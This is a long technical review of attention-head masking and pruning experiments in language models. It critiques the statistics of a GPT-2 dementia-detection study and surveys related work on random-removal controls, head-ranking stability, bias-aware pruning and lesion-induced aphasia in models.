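In GPT-2 small, log perplexity rose almost in a straight line, so masking each further batch of heads multiplied perplexity by about the same factor. In large and XL, log perplexity stayed relatively flat until 40 to 50% of the heads were masked and then rose faster and faster, so perplexity itself must have grown faster than exponentially from that point.

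Li and colleagues describe the smaller models as degrading linearly, but a straight line fits medium slightly worse than it fits large. The curves for small and XL clearly differ in shape, while those for medium and large are harder to classify.

The endpoints also limit the shape each curve can take. With every head masked, a model can use only the current token and its position. Larger models normally start with a lower log perplexity, so if all four end up about equally bad, the larger ones have further to rise. A curve that stays flat for the first half has to make the whole rise in the second half, so XL's flat start explains some of its later steepness.

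Li and colleagues compared the models' log perplexities with Dunn's test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The small model differed significantly from XL (adjusted p < 0.01), as did the medium model (p < 0.05). They report no significant difference between any other two sizes.

This test is not well suited to the question because it compares the heights of the curves, not their shapes. XL predicts text better than small before any masking, so their log perplexities could differ significantly even if masking damaged both equally. Subtracting each model's starting value first would give a better comparison. The points on a curve are also not independent, because each mask includes all the heads from the previous one, and it is unclear whether the test allowed for this.

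When Li and colleagues zeroed embedding columns instead of attention heads, log perplexity hardly changed in any of the four sizes until 40 to 50% of the columns were gone, and then it rose sharply. Differences between sizes were not significant under Dunn's test. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra resilience of large models lies in the attention mechanism.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The comparison does show that the difference between sizes doesn't appear with every kind of damage. But Li and colleagues removed the columns in an arbitrary order and the heads in a ranked one. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix at the end of the model to turn the residual stream into logits, so zeroing columns probably damages both the input and the output. They also did not mask the feed-forward networks, and larger models might be just as resilient to that.

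### Telling speakers apart with two perplexities

To classify a speaker, Li and colleagues divided the original model's perplexity on the transcript by the masked model's:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{masked}}}=e^{\,\log\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{original}}-\log\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{masked}}}$$

The method assumes that masking makes healthy speech much harder to predict but adds less difficulty to the speech of patients, which is less predictable to begin with. Patients should therefore have higher ratios. In this invented example, the speaker counts as a patient if the ratio is above 0.65:

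| Speaker | Log perplexity, original | Log perplexity, masked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| With dementia | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.74 |

Li and colleagues set the threshold at the point where the method misses as large a share of patients as it wrongly flags among healthy people. They also report the AUC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the best results for each model:

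| GPT-2 size | Heads masked (top + bottom) | Heads left | Share masked | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 (6 + 6) | 132 | 8% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 92 (46 + 46) | 292 | 24% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Large | 388 (194 + 194) | 332 | 54% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XL | 1,080 (540 + 540) | 120 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Li and colleagues see the rising share as further evidence of reserve, since a larger model needs a larger share of its heads masked to classify speakers as well as a smaller one. They also point out that masking 12 heads in GPT-2 small works about as well as GPT-D did, with far fewer masked parameters.

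Accuracy is not a good measure of damage, though. A nearly intact masked model and one that is close to useless can be equally accurate, because classification depends only on whether masking affects the two groups differently. Suppose heavier masking raises the masked model's log perplexity by another 1.0 on every transcript. All ratios shrink by a factor of 2.7, to 0.20 and 0.27 in the example. With the threshold lowered to match, the method classifies every speaker as before.

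This seems to have happened here. Small reached its best result with 92% of its heads still on, while XL reached its best with only 10% left, far along the steep part of its curve. The two models classified speakers about equally well at those points, but masking had damaged them to different degrees. The last table therefore doesn't show how much masking causes the same damage in each model.

### Choosing the best mask on the test transcripts

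The accuracies are also likely too high. In 2024 the researchers measured accuracy on the 48 test transcripts at every masking level, reported the highest value, and set the threshold on the same transcripts. In 2022 they had chosen a pattern of damage on the training transcripts and tested it on others.

How much this helps depends on how many levels they tried and how similar the results were across levels. If the true accuracy were 75% at each of 20 levels and the results were independent, the best result would average about 86%. But the same people appear at every level, and each mask includes all the heads in the previous one, so the real advantage must be smaller.

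Other methods tested on the same 48 transcripts give an idea of the size of the problem. In *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models*, Xiao, Christensen and Goetze (2025) trained each of three methods 50 times with different random seeds. The first two compare the perplexities of one model fine-tuned on patients' transcripts and another fine-tuned on those of healthy speakers. The third uses only short strings of characters, which it classifies with random forests, a method that combines many decision trees.

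| Method | Average accuracy of 50 runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of GPT-2 models | 86.2% | 89.6% |
| Pair of Mistral 7B models | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Random forests | 82.8% | 95.8% |

Reporting only the best run would have added 3 to 13 percentage points and ranked the weakest method first. The average for a pair of GPT-2 models is higher than the best result from masking, although those models had to be trained on transcripts from patients.

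With 48 speakers, each person accounts for 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. The accuracies in the masking experiment correspond to 40 correct answers for small and medium and 39 for large and XL, so the four results are practically identical. Even without any selection, 40 out of 48 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 70% to 91%. More recent work on this dataset, such as *LLM-Anchored Paralinguistic Enrichment for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), uses cross-validation and leaves out one speaker at a time.

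The masking level at which accuracy peaks is uncertain for the same reason. Li and colleagues report that accuracy fluctuated in all four models after peaking. If many masking levels work about equally well, a few borderline speakers determine which one scores highest. The peaks do move from 8% to 90% in order of model size, but four randomly placed peaks would fall in that order one time in 24, so the pattern is suggestive but not strong evidence.

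Embedding columns also produced good classifiers, but only after Li and colleagues had removed most of them:

| GPT-2 size | Columns zeroed | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 714 of 768 | 93% | 0.75 |
| Medium | 675 of 1,024 | 66% | 0.85 |
| Large | 1,113 of 1,280 | 87% | 0.79 |
| XL | 1,050 of 1,600 | 66% | 0.81 |

Li and colleagues call zeroing columns far less effective than masking heads. Measured by the share removed, that is true for small and medium, but XL took fewer columns than heads. Zeroing columns in medium also gave the highest accuracy in the experiment, 0.85. The average accuracy over the four sizes is 0.80 for columns and 0.82 for heads, a difference of one speaker.

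The 2024 results don't establish whether the masked models imitate dementia. In 2022 the researchers checked text written by the damaged model for signs of dementia, but in 2024 they reported only perplexities and classifications. Perplexity shows that a model is getting worse but not in what way, as *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and lesions in language models often produce machine-like noise that no patient would say.

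### What masking both ends leaves out

The mask takes equal numbers of heads from the top and bottom of the ranking, so reversing the ranking wouldn't change which heads are masked. In XL, for example, masking 90% of the heads turns off the 540 highest-ranked and 540 lowest-ranked and leaves the middle 120 on. A perfect ranking and its reverse therefore give identical curves, so the curves can't show whether the ranking put the important heads at the right end.

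This also means that anyone who only wants to repeat the curves can do so without the missing rank direction. With the published ranks, the first 12 heads masked in GPT-2 small are the same whichever end is the important one: 0.1, 0.9, 0.10, 1.7, 5.9 and 11.8 from one end, and 4.8, 4.10, 7.10, 8.11, 9.9 and 9.10 from the other.

The two-sided curve may not even differ from random removal. Take an invented model with eight heads. Removing them raises log perplexity by 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and so on down to 0.01, the effects simply add up, and the ranking is perfect:

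| Heads masked | Top first | Bottom first | Both ends | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The first two columns of results are far apart, as they should be with a good ranking. Masking from both ends gives the same straight line as random removal, because each important head is masked together with an unimportant one. So the nearly straight line for GPT-2 small could come from either an excellent ranking or a useless one.

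The flat part of the XL curve is even harder to interpret. At 50%, the 300 heads ranked most important and the 300 ranked least important are masked, yet log perplexity has hardly changed. Perhaps XL can do without its 300 most important heads because others take over, which would be evidence of reserve. Or the flat curve may only reflect a poor ranking, with the heads that XL needs for this text mostly in the middle, where this method removes them last.

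A random control would help to decide between them, but Li and colleagues did not include one. The nearest substitute comes from Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's experiment with gates. When they removed 558 of XL's 1,200 heads (47%) at random, log perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 3.26 to 4.52, which would be a rise of 0.55 in base 10. Li and colleagues used different texts and test conditions, so the comparison can't establish that their two-sided mask does less damage than a random one. If it does, the heads in the middle of the ranking must matter more than average, which would be unexpected in a good ranking.

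Three curves, for masking from the top, from the bottom and at random, would answer most of these questions, because they would show which heads XL depends on and which can be removed with little harm. Li and colleagues could have drawn these curves with the rankings they already had. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design in newer models, comparing the effects of removing one type of head first, removing the opposite type first, and removing heads at random.

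To explain the classification results, they suggest that fine-tuned models combine task-specific heads, at the top of the ranking, with task-agnostic heads, at the bottom, and that both matter for detecting dementia. Testing this would also require separate curves for each end, but they always masked both ends together. In GPT-2 small, either group of six heads could account for the whole effect.

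### Do larger models have more reserve?

Li and colleagues infer from the curves that larger models are disproportionately resilient. The simplest version of this claim is well supported, at least for this text and these masks, because XL could lose a much larger share of its heads than small could before its predictions got clearly worse. It is less clear that this should be called reserve.

Reserve means performing better than expected for a given amount of damage, so damage has to be measured separately from performance. Li and colleagues measured it as the share of heads masked. But half the heads in XL may contribute much less to a picture description than half the heads in small. XL learned from the same training text with more than eight times as many heads, and a short description of a kitchen theft uses only part of what it learned. If half of XL's heads do contribute less, masking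 them does less damage.

Li and colleagues describe a related distinction that brain researchers make between passive and active models of reserve. In passive models, a bigger brain has more neurons to lose before it falls below some critical level. In active models, other networks take over the work of the damaged ones. Li and colleagues say that their experiment does not separate the two. For language models, the passive version would mean that large models contain more heads they can spare. The active version would be compensation, which researchers can measure directly.

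In the name task, Gupta and colleagues found that larger models compensate less for losing heads with the same direct contribution. In a second test, on 2,000 new sentences, they removed heads that had contributed about 0.8 logits. The three smaller Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, compensated for the full amount, while the three larger ones, with 2.8 to 12 billion, still lost 0.48 to 0.58 logits.

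Part of the reason is that heads that lower the right name's lead have a larger effect in small models. In the smallest Pythia model, two such heads normally lower the lead by about 1.1 logits, or a quarter of it. When the heads that support the right name are removed, these two have less to suppress, and most of the lost lead comes back. In the largest model, the same kind of head lowers the lead by only 0.2 logits, so little of the loss can be recovered this way. GPT-2 XL is in between, at 0.41 logits or 9% of the lead.

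Gupta and colleagues also masked half of all heads at random in the Pythia models, which is closer to what Li and colleagues did. Compensation then showed no steady trend with model size, but it declined with size when they picked masks that happened to remove many of the heads most important for the task. They never masked the suppressing heads, whereas masking based on a gradient ranking can remove them.

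These results are compatible with the GPT-2 curves, because the name task uses a small set of heads, while predicting a whole description uses many. But they make the active version of reserve an unlikely explanation for the flat start in XL, and spare heads seem more likely.

Two other experiments point towards spare capacity. In *GPTailor* (2025), a 13-billion-parameter model kept more of its performance than a 7-billion-parameter one when both lost whole layers, which the paper attributes to redundancy that grows with size. The comparison covers only two sizes, and the method also merged several versions of each model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing layers.

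*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that removing heads that help with ambiguous words harmed a model with 14 million parameters about 30 times more than one with 410 million. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so if each test removed the same number of heads from both models, it removed a share 16 times as large from the smaller one. If the harm is proportional to that share, spare capacity in the larger model could account for only the remaining factor of about two (30 / 16).

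Comparing GPT-2's four sizes doesn't isolate the effect of the number of heads either. XL also has more layers, a wider residual stream and larger feed-forward networks than small, and any of these could make it more tolerant of masking. Zeroing heads also gives later layers an unfamiliar input, which may affect a 12-layer model differently from a 48-layer one.

Li and colleagues do not regard GPT-2 as an accurate model of the brain and claim no causal link to human cognition. They list as limitations the small datasets, the restriction to American English and to mostly White participants from one part of the United States, and a head ranking that may not carry over to other texts. They propose comparing models of the same size and architecture that differ in the amount and quality of their training text, as a counterpart to education in people. Because the models would have the same number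 of heads, any difference in resilience would have to come from training.

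## From 2023: rankings tested against random removal, other texts, other seeds and other measures

The 2024 masking curves are based on one ranking per model, one picture and one measure, with no random control. Other researchers have tested head rankings on each of these points, mostly in other models and with other scores.

### Random removal and model size

The curve for OPT-66B, a much larger language model from Meta, also starts flat, like GPT-2 XL's. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) computed the 2019 gradient score for all 4,608 of its heads. They used 14 tasks, including science questions and common-sense reasoning, and gave the model only a prompt with the question and zero, one or five solved examples, without fine-tuning. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads, 10% at a time, average accuracy changed little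 until about 70% of the heads were gone.

The feed-forward networks were much harder to remove. Average accuracy held until about 20% of them were gone when the prompt had no solved examples, and until about 10% were gone when it had some. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward networks together lowered average accuracy by 5 percentage points when the prompt had no examples.

OPT-66B lost a larger share of its heads than GPT-2 XL before getting worse, but its test was easier. Bansal and colleagues removed heads only from the bottom of the ranking, and they measured accuracy, which can stay flat while the loss rises. On two tasks, accuracy without examples rose after 70% of the heads were removed, so it may be a noisy measure there. Their pruning curves have no random control, but random removal on a similar scale badly damaged GPT-2 XL in Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's experiment.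 If OPT-66B is at all similar, using the ranking to choose heads prevented much of that damage.

For GPT-2 small, a random comparison is available. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, ranked heads by a score meant to capture interactions within a layer, then measured perplexity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The increases in log perplexity in the table are calculated from the perplexities:

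| Heads removed | Perplexity | Rise in log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 0 |
| Lowest-ranked 5% | 30.1 | 0.06 |
| Lowest-ranked 10% | 31.6 | 0.11 |
| Lowest-ranked 20% | 33.4 | 0.16 |
| Random 20% | about 38.0 | 0.29 |

The percentages are approximate because Bouchaffra removed whole heads from every layer. One head in twelve, for example, appears as 5% but is really 8.3%. At 20%, random removal raised log perplexity almost twice as much as ranked removal. Up to about 12%, random removal sometimes raised it less. Bouchaffra attributes this to chance but doesn't give the number of random draws in the main text, so it is hard to say how reliable either result is.

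The score itself probably contains very little about interactions. For each of 500 problems, Bouchaffra recorded which position got a head's largest attention weight at each token. The score combines the entropy $H_i$ of these sequences, which measures how much they vary, with the mutual information $I(i;j)$, which measures how much one head's sequence reveals about another's:

$$\phi_i=H_i+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}I(i;j)$$

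With 500 problems, the entropy is at most ln 500, or 6.215, which it reaches when every problem produces a different sequence. In the first layer of BERT, the mutual information between almost all pairs of heads was 6.215, so nearly every problem had its own sequence in nearly every head. This is unsurprising for long sequences and reveals little about the heads.

In GPT-2's first layer, the values ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2. If each of the other eleven heads identifies every problem uniquely, then $I(i;j)=H_i$ and the score becomes $H_i+\tfrac{11}{2}H_i=6.5\,H_i$. The ranking then depends only on how varied each head's attention pattern is, and the heads with the most repetitive patterns are removed first. The formula also gives a higher score to a head that shares more information with others, although such a head should be easier to replace. Bouchaffra's general definition of an interaction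 would give the two terms opposite signs.

A crude score can therefore beat random removal. Beating it is a minimum requirement for a ranking, but it is only weak evidence that the theory behind the score is right.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, plotted one curve for removing heads from one end of a ranking, one for removing them from the other end, and one for removing them at random. They gave people and language models everyday problems such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around", then asked where the painting was now. In Google's gemma-4-12b, they compared the effects of two changes to each head's output, one from a problem with a different relation, such as South for North, and one from a problem with a different object, such as a mountain for the painting. Heads are "abstraction-sensitive" if changing the relation had the larger effect,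 and "content-sensitive" if changing the object did.

They then zeroed up to half of all heads and measured how well the model's preferences still matched human accuracy. The match fell quickly when they removed content-sensitive heads, but removing abstraction-sensitive heads lowered it less than removing random heads, averaged over five random draws at each step. The result held when they combined 15 models.

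A random control matched by layer would be fairer, because content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where zeroing often does more general damage. Studdiford and Lupyan also drew the random heads from those outside both ranked sets. Since one ranking is the reverse of the other, too few heads remain for a random set of the same size once each ranked set contains more than a third of the heads. The comparison is therefore clearest at the start of the curves, where the difference between content-sensitive and random heads was already large.

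### Heads that matter everywhere

Even if a ranking beats random removal, its top heads may have little to do with the task. Saha Roy (*Characterize Then Distill*, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads. The model read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. A code such as N18.9 starts with a letter for a broad clinical area. The model writes codes one character at a time, so each choice is a single token.

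For each choice, Saha Roy measured the margin, the chosen token's logit minus a combined score for its competitors. A head's importance is how much this margin drops when the head's output is replaced with its average over the summary. Saha Roy then repeated the procedure at positions in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, with a random letter as the supposed choice. At these null positions, importance was significantly positive for 309 heads and significantly negative for 282. Together these are 37% of all heads, even though the test was set to keep false discoveries to about 5% of all discoveries.

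The test may have been sound. It checks whether a head's average effect differs from zero, and many heads affect the logits of letters at any position in the text. Those effects are real but unrelated to choosing a diagnosis, and more data would make them look even more significant.

Saha Roy's correction subtracts a head's importance at null positions from its importance at real choices:

$$I_h^{\text{specific}}=I_h^{\text{choice}}-I_h^{\text{null}}$$

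Two invented heads show what this changes:

| Head | Importance at choices | Importance at null positions | Corrected importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| K | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The correction moves K ahead of J into first place, because nearly all of J's effect also occurs at positions where there is nothing to choose. To check the method, Saha Roy compared one half of the null positions with the other half, and this time no head was significant.

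The corrected ranking did far better than random sets of the same size. The table shows how much of the margin for the first letter disappeared. A value above 1 means that the model no longer preferred its original choice, and a negative value means that its preference became stronger:

| Heads removed, of 1,600 | Top of the ranking | Random | Bottom of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
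| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 |

Saha Roy also ran the model on another patient's summary, for which it favoured a different letter, and copied in the top eight heads' outputs from the original run. This restored 67% of the original choice, while copying the outputs of eight random heads restored none.

Pruning with a corrected ranking is risky. As the last column of the table shows, removing the bottom 100 heads did almost as much damage as removing the top 100. A head with a large general effect can end up at the bottom after the subtraction because it matters even more at null positions than at choices. The uncorrected ranking is therefore the one suited to finding heads that a model can do without, while the corrected ranking is suited to finding task-specific heads.

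Log perplexity has no obvious null positions, since a language model predicts something at every token. But a researcher could score GPT-2's heads on descriptions of the "Cookie Theft" picture and on unrelated text, then subtract the second score from the first. The top heads in the corrected ranking would matter more for the picture than for English in general.

### Other tasks and other prompts

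General heads may also explain why rankings for different tasks resemble each other. Bansal and colleagues found substantial overlap in which heads mattered across their 14 tasks and across prompts with different numbers of solved examples. They averaged the scores over all 14 tasks to get a "universal" ranking, which also worked, to varying degrees, on two further datasets, one with mathematics questions and one that asks for the last word of a passage. Averaging over many tasks favours heads that matter across tasks, so the overlap alone doesn't show that OPT-66B has a special set of heads for learning from examples.

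This goes further than the 2019 comparison between datasets, which changed the text but kept the task. The overlap between tasks was much smaller in fine-tuned BERT, where Prasanna and colleagues found little more than expected by chance. Bansal and colleagues scored one unchanged model on every task, which avoids the variation that fine-tuning adds.

Changing only the prompt can alter a ranking. Saha Roy repeated the diagnosis experiment with a shortlist of codes in place of all 5,651. The corrected rankings for the two prompts had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.63, depending on the kind of choice, and shared 31 or 32 of their top 40 heads. Two random sets of 40 would share one on average. The top 40 was therefore quite stable, but its order was less so. The head that had ranked first for the initial letter dropped out of the top eight, and copying the outputs of the new top eight restored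 47% of the choice instead of 67%.

Adding more examples of the same kind changes a ranking less. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-1.7B by how much the model needs them to find facts hidden in long texts. They report that the order was already stable with about six examples. The model relies mostly on a few heads for this task, which makes them easy to find, so a ranking for general log perplexity probably needs many more examples.

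Tan and colleagues also penalised heads that matter for only one version of the task. They tested five versions and multiplied each head's score by the share of versions in which the head passed a threshold. A head with a score of 0.6 that passes in only one version drops to 0.12, below a head that passes in all five and keeps its score of 0.2. They used the ranking to choose which heads kept full attention, and gave the others a form that takes less computation instead of removing them.

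### Retraining the model from scratch

All these tests use one set of trained weights. OpenAI released one GPT-2 small, but training the same architecture again from different random starting weights would produce another model with similar predictions. Nothing in training fixes the order of heads within a layer, so head 5 of layer 3 need not do the same job in both models. A ranking by head number therefore applies only to the model it came from.

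The more interesting question is whether a retrained model has a similar head somewhere in the same layer. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small models in 26 configurations. For models with 2, 4 or 8 layers, they trained 50 copies of each configuration. For the GPT-2 small architecture, they trained five copies on 9 billion tokens of web text. Then they measured the stability of each head $h$ in a chosen copy $m$:

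$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_{j}\ \mathrm{sim}\bigl(A_h^{m},A_j^{n}\bigr)$$

$N$ is the number of copies, and $A_h^m$ is the head's table of attention weights on a given text. The similarity is a cosine averaged over 100 texts, and it equals 1 for identical patterns. For each other copy, the formula takes the highest similarity among all heads $j$ in the same layer, then averages these values.

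Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models and on longer texts. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer, stability rose slightly but the pattern stayed the same.

Part of the dip may come from the measure itself. The researchers also found that heads in early and late layers closely resemble others in their own layer, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. If all the heads in a layer are alike, a good match for any of them will be easy to find in another copy. Comparing each match with the average similarity of heads in the layer would help show how much of the dip this explains. The measure also compares only attention patterns, not the heads' outputs.

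Training with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, gave clearly more stable heads than training with Adam in the 8-layer and 12-layer models. Perplexity stayed nearly the same, so models that predict text about equally well can differ in how reproducible their heads are. The residual stream was more stable than the heads under both optimizers, which suggests that different sets of heads can add up to similar results.

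Bali and colleagues then removed heads and compared each one's stability with the resulting change in perplexity. Within a layer, the correlation was small and noisy, but it became more negative in later layers, where less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer. If this holds up, the heads ranked most important in a late layer of the released GPT-2 may be the ones that another training run would not reproduce.

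The unstable results from Causal Head Gating are a separate problem, because there only the gates were retrained and the model stayed the same. Bali and colleagues did not rank the heads of every copy by perplexity and compare the rankings, so it remains unclear, for instance, whether every copy of GPT-2 small would have a few dominant heads and a large majority that hardly matter.

### One head in the first layer

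The released GPT-2 small has a dominant head. Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, found it while studying how a noun's fit with a verb affects the model's predictions. For example, "shattered" is easier to predict in "the plate that the butler accidentally shattered" than in "the letter that the butler accidentally shattered". Ryu measured this difference in surprisal, the verb's negative log probability in bits.

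To find the heads involved, Ryu looked for those in which the verb gave more attention to the plausible noun than to the implausible one in over 70% of sentence sets. The noun was either the verb's object, like the plate, or a distractor elsewhere in the sentence, like a cup that the butler is carrying, and a head had to pass for both. Ryu counted 18 such heads, zeroed them and compared the result with 100 random sets of 18:

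| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Effect of a plausible object, in bits | Effect of a plausible distractor, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 1.57 |
| 18 random heads | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| Head 0.10 alone | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 18 plausibility heads | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Removing the 18 plausibility heads left neither effect statistically significant. Removing just one of these heads, head 10 of layer 0, lowered the effect in the first column by 3.52 bits, compared with 4.04 for the whole group. Its attention pattern had not stood out. Two other heads picked the plausible noun 95% of the time, but removing them had much smaller effects.

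Head 0.10 also makes the random control less fair than it looks, because the plausibility set always contains it but a random set of 18 of the 144 heads contains it only one time in eight. A better control would include head 0.10 in every random set or leave it out of both groups.

Ryu suspected that head 0.10 helps with prediction in general and tested this on a 41-sentence story by Hans Christian Andersen. Removing the head raised what Ryu calls perplexity from 5.47 to 7.27. Ryu's formula averages the surprisal in bits and never takes the exponential, so the rise is 1.80 bits, or 1.25 in natural logarithms, and ordinary perplexity rose from about 44 to about 154. Treating the reported values as ordinary perplexities would give a rise of only 0.28 in log perplexity.

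For 95% of the heads, removal changed the result by less than 0.1 bits (0.07 nats). Removing head 0.10 therefore did at least 18 times as much damage as removing almost any other head. Some of that damage may come from setting the head's output to zero, since Ryu did not try replacing the output with its average.

Head 0.10 is also among the six heads at one end of the ranking from picture descriptions, if that ranking numbers layers and heads from 0, as Ryu does. In that case, that end probably holds the most important heads, and head 0.10 would also be among the 12 heads that Li and colleagues masked to get their best classifier from GPT-2 small. Masking it alone would show how much of their result depends on that one head.

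A dominant head also affects how many random draws a control needs. If each draw removes 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, there is a 60% chance that none of five draws includes head 0.10, and the random curve would then show only a mild rise in perplexity. If one draw does include it, the average jumps. With so few draws, a researcher should report each one separately, or at least note which include head 0.10.

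### Ranking by perplexity and by bias

A head with little effect on log perplexity can still affect what a model writes. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, used this to reduce social bias in GPT-2 and five other models. They prompted the models with sentences about different groups of people and rated the toxicity of the continuations with a classifier. They measured bias as the sum of the absolute differences between each group's toxicity and the average over groups. If continuations about two groups score 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

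They removed each head alone and measured the change in perplexity on WikiText-2 and the change in bias. This gave two rankings, which they combined in two steps. First they protected a fixed share of the heads, the ones that matter most for perplexity. From the rest they removed the heads that contribute most to bias. An invented model with four heads, half of them protected, shows the effect:

| Head | Rise in perplexity when removed | Fall in bias when removed | Result |
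|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.08 | Protected |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.01 | Protected |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | Removed first |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.02 | Removed last |

Ranking by perplexity alone would remove head 4 first and make the model slightly more biased, while ranking by bias alone would remove head 1 and damage the model's predictions.

In GPT-2, the combined method lowered gender bias by 19.5%. In the other models, the reduction ranged from 8% in Llama 2 to 39.5% in the smaller of two GPT-Neo models. Zayed and colleagues removed up to 20% of the heads and compared their method with five others: random removal, the gradient score, the size of the weights, and each of the two rankings alone. Only the combined method consistently reduced bias while keeping the rise in perplexity fairly small. They chose the heads using a fifth of the prompts and tested on the rest, so the reduction holds on prompts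 that weren't used for ranking.

They acknowledge that their rankings ignore interactions between heads, but found the simplification good enough in practice. Bias as they define it could also fall just because damage to the model made all continuations less toxic. If toxicity halved, the scores in the example would be 0.3 and 0.4 and the bias would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the relative difference between the groups was unchanged. Reporting average toxicity next to bias would show whether this happened.

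### What damaged models write

In 2026, two groups of researchers used aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage, to describe the errors that perplexity doesn't measure.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion parameters each. They zeroed 25 to 100% of the weights in one attention or feed-forward matrix of one layer at a time. Another language model then checked the damaged models' answers for 21 symptoms from a test called the Text Aphasia Battery.

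At least one symptom appeared in a similar share of answers after attention damage (56.8%) and feed-forward damage (59.4%). The kinds of symptoms differed more consistently. Feed-forward damage led to more answers that were vague, off-topic or formulaic, while attention damage led to relatively more problems with fluency and word form. Damage to early layers led to more errors of grammar and meaning, and damage to later layers led to more problems with fluency and word form.

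These differences are reliable but small. The symptoms most typical of feed-forward damage were about one to two percentage points above the average for all damaged models. Roll and colleagues also zeroed random weights throughout a layer's matrices, so the results don't show what any single head does.

Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing part of a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. Zeroing 25% of the weights in one type of feed-forward matrix across several layers at once left the model stuck repeating itself in 41% of answers. The same damage to the attention keys did so in 2%. This fits with the results for OPT-66B, where removing attention heads also did much less harm than removing feed-forward networks.

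*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a search for individual heads in 11 models, including GPT-2 XL. The models had to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers judged whether the answer resembled Broca's aphasia, which makes speech halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves it fluent but with little meaning. It had a separate category for the kind of noise that only machines produce. The search had three steps:

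1. Zero each head alone and rank the heads by how much the answer then resembles the target type of aphasia.
2. Zero heads together in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5.
3. Switch heads back on, one at a time or in batches, as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

The search reached its target in 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and type of aphasia, counting "any aphasia" as a type. In the other 12, the model produced machine-like noise. But the search tried many masks on one answer and stopped when the classifier's output matched the target, so it may have found a set of heads that happened to work for that answer.

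The test on new prompts supports this suspicion. Masks chosen to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia did so in only 1 of 184 other answers. The masks still impaired the models' answers, however. A typical answer from a masked model had 2.7 of 19 aphasia symptoms, compared with none for the intact models, and the number of correct short answers fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15.

For the same model and story, the masks for the two types of aphasia also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller mask, three times as many as expected by chance. When removing a head made the answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made it more like Wernicke's too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. The ranking in the first step therefore mostly reflected how much removing a head disturbed the answer, and hardly reflected the type of disturbance.

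Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream worked better than switching off heads. The researchers computed the vector from the difference between the model's internal states on patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts. In the same models, 67 of 153 answers to new prompts showed the intended type of aphasia with the vector, compared with 1 of 139 with the masks. The models can evidently produce the two types of speech separately, even though the search found no set of heads that controls one of them across prompts.

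In GPT-2 XL, the masks raised the number of symptoms per answer from 0.8 to 2.6. On multiple-choice questions about world history and general facts, the log probability of the right answer fell by only 0.24. GPT-2 XL may have answered few of those questions correctly even without the masks, but the results show that a model's writing can change visibly when its probabilities change only modestly.
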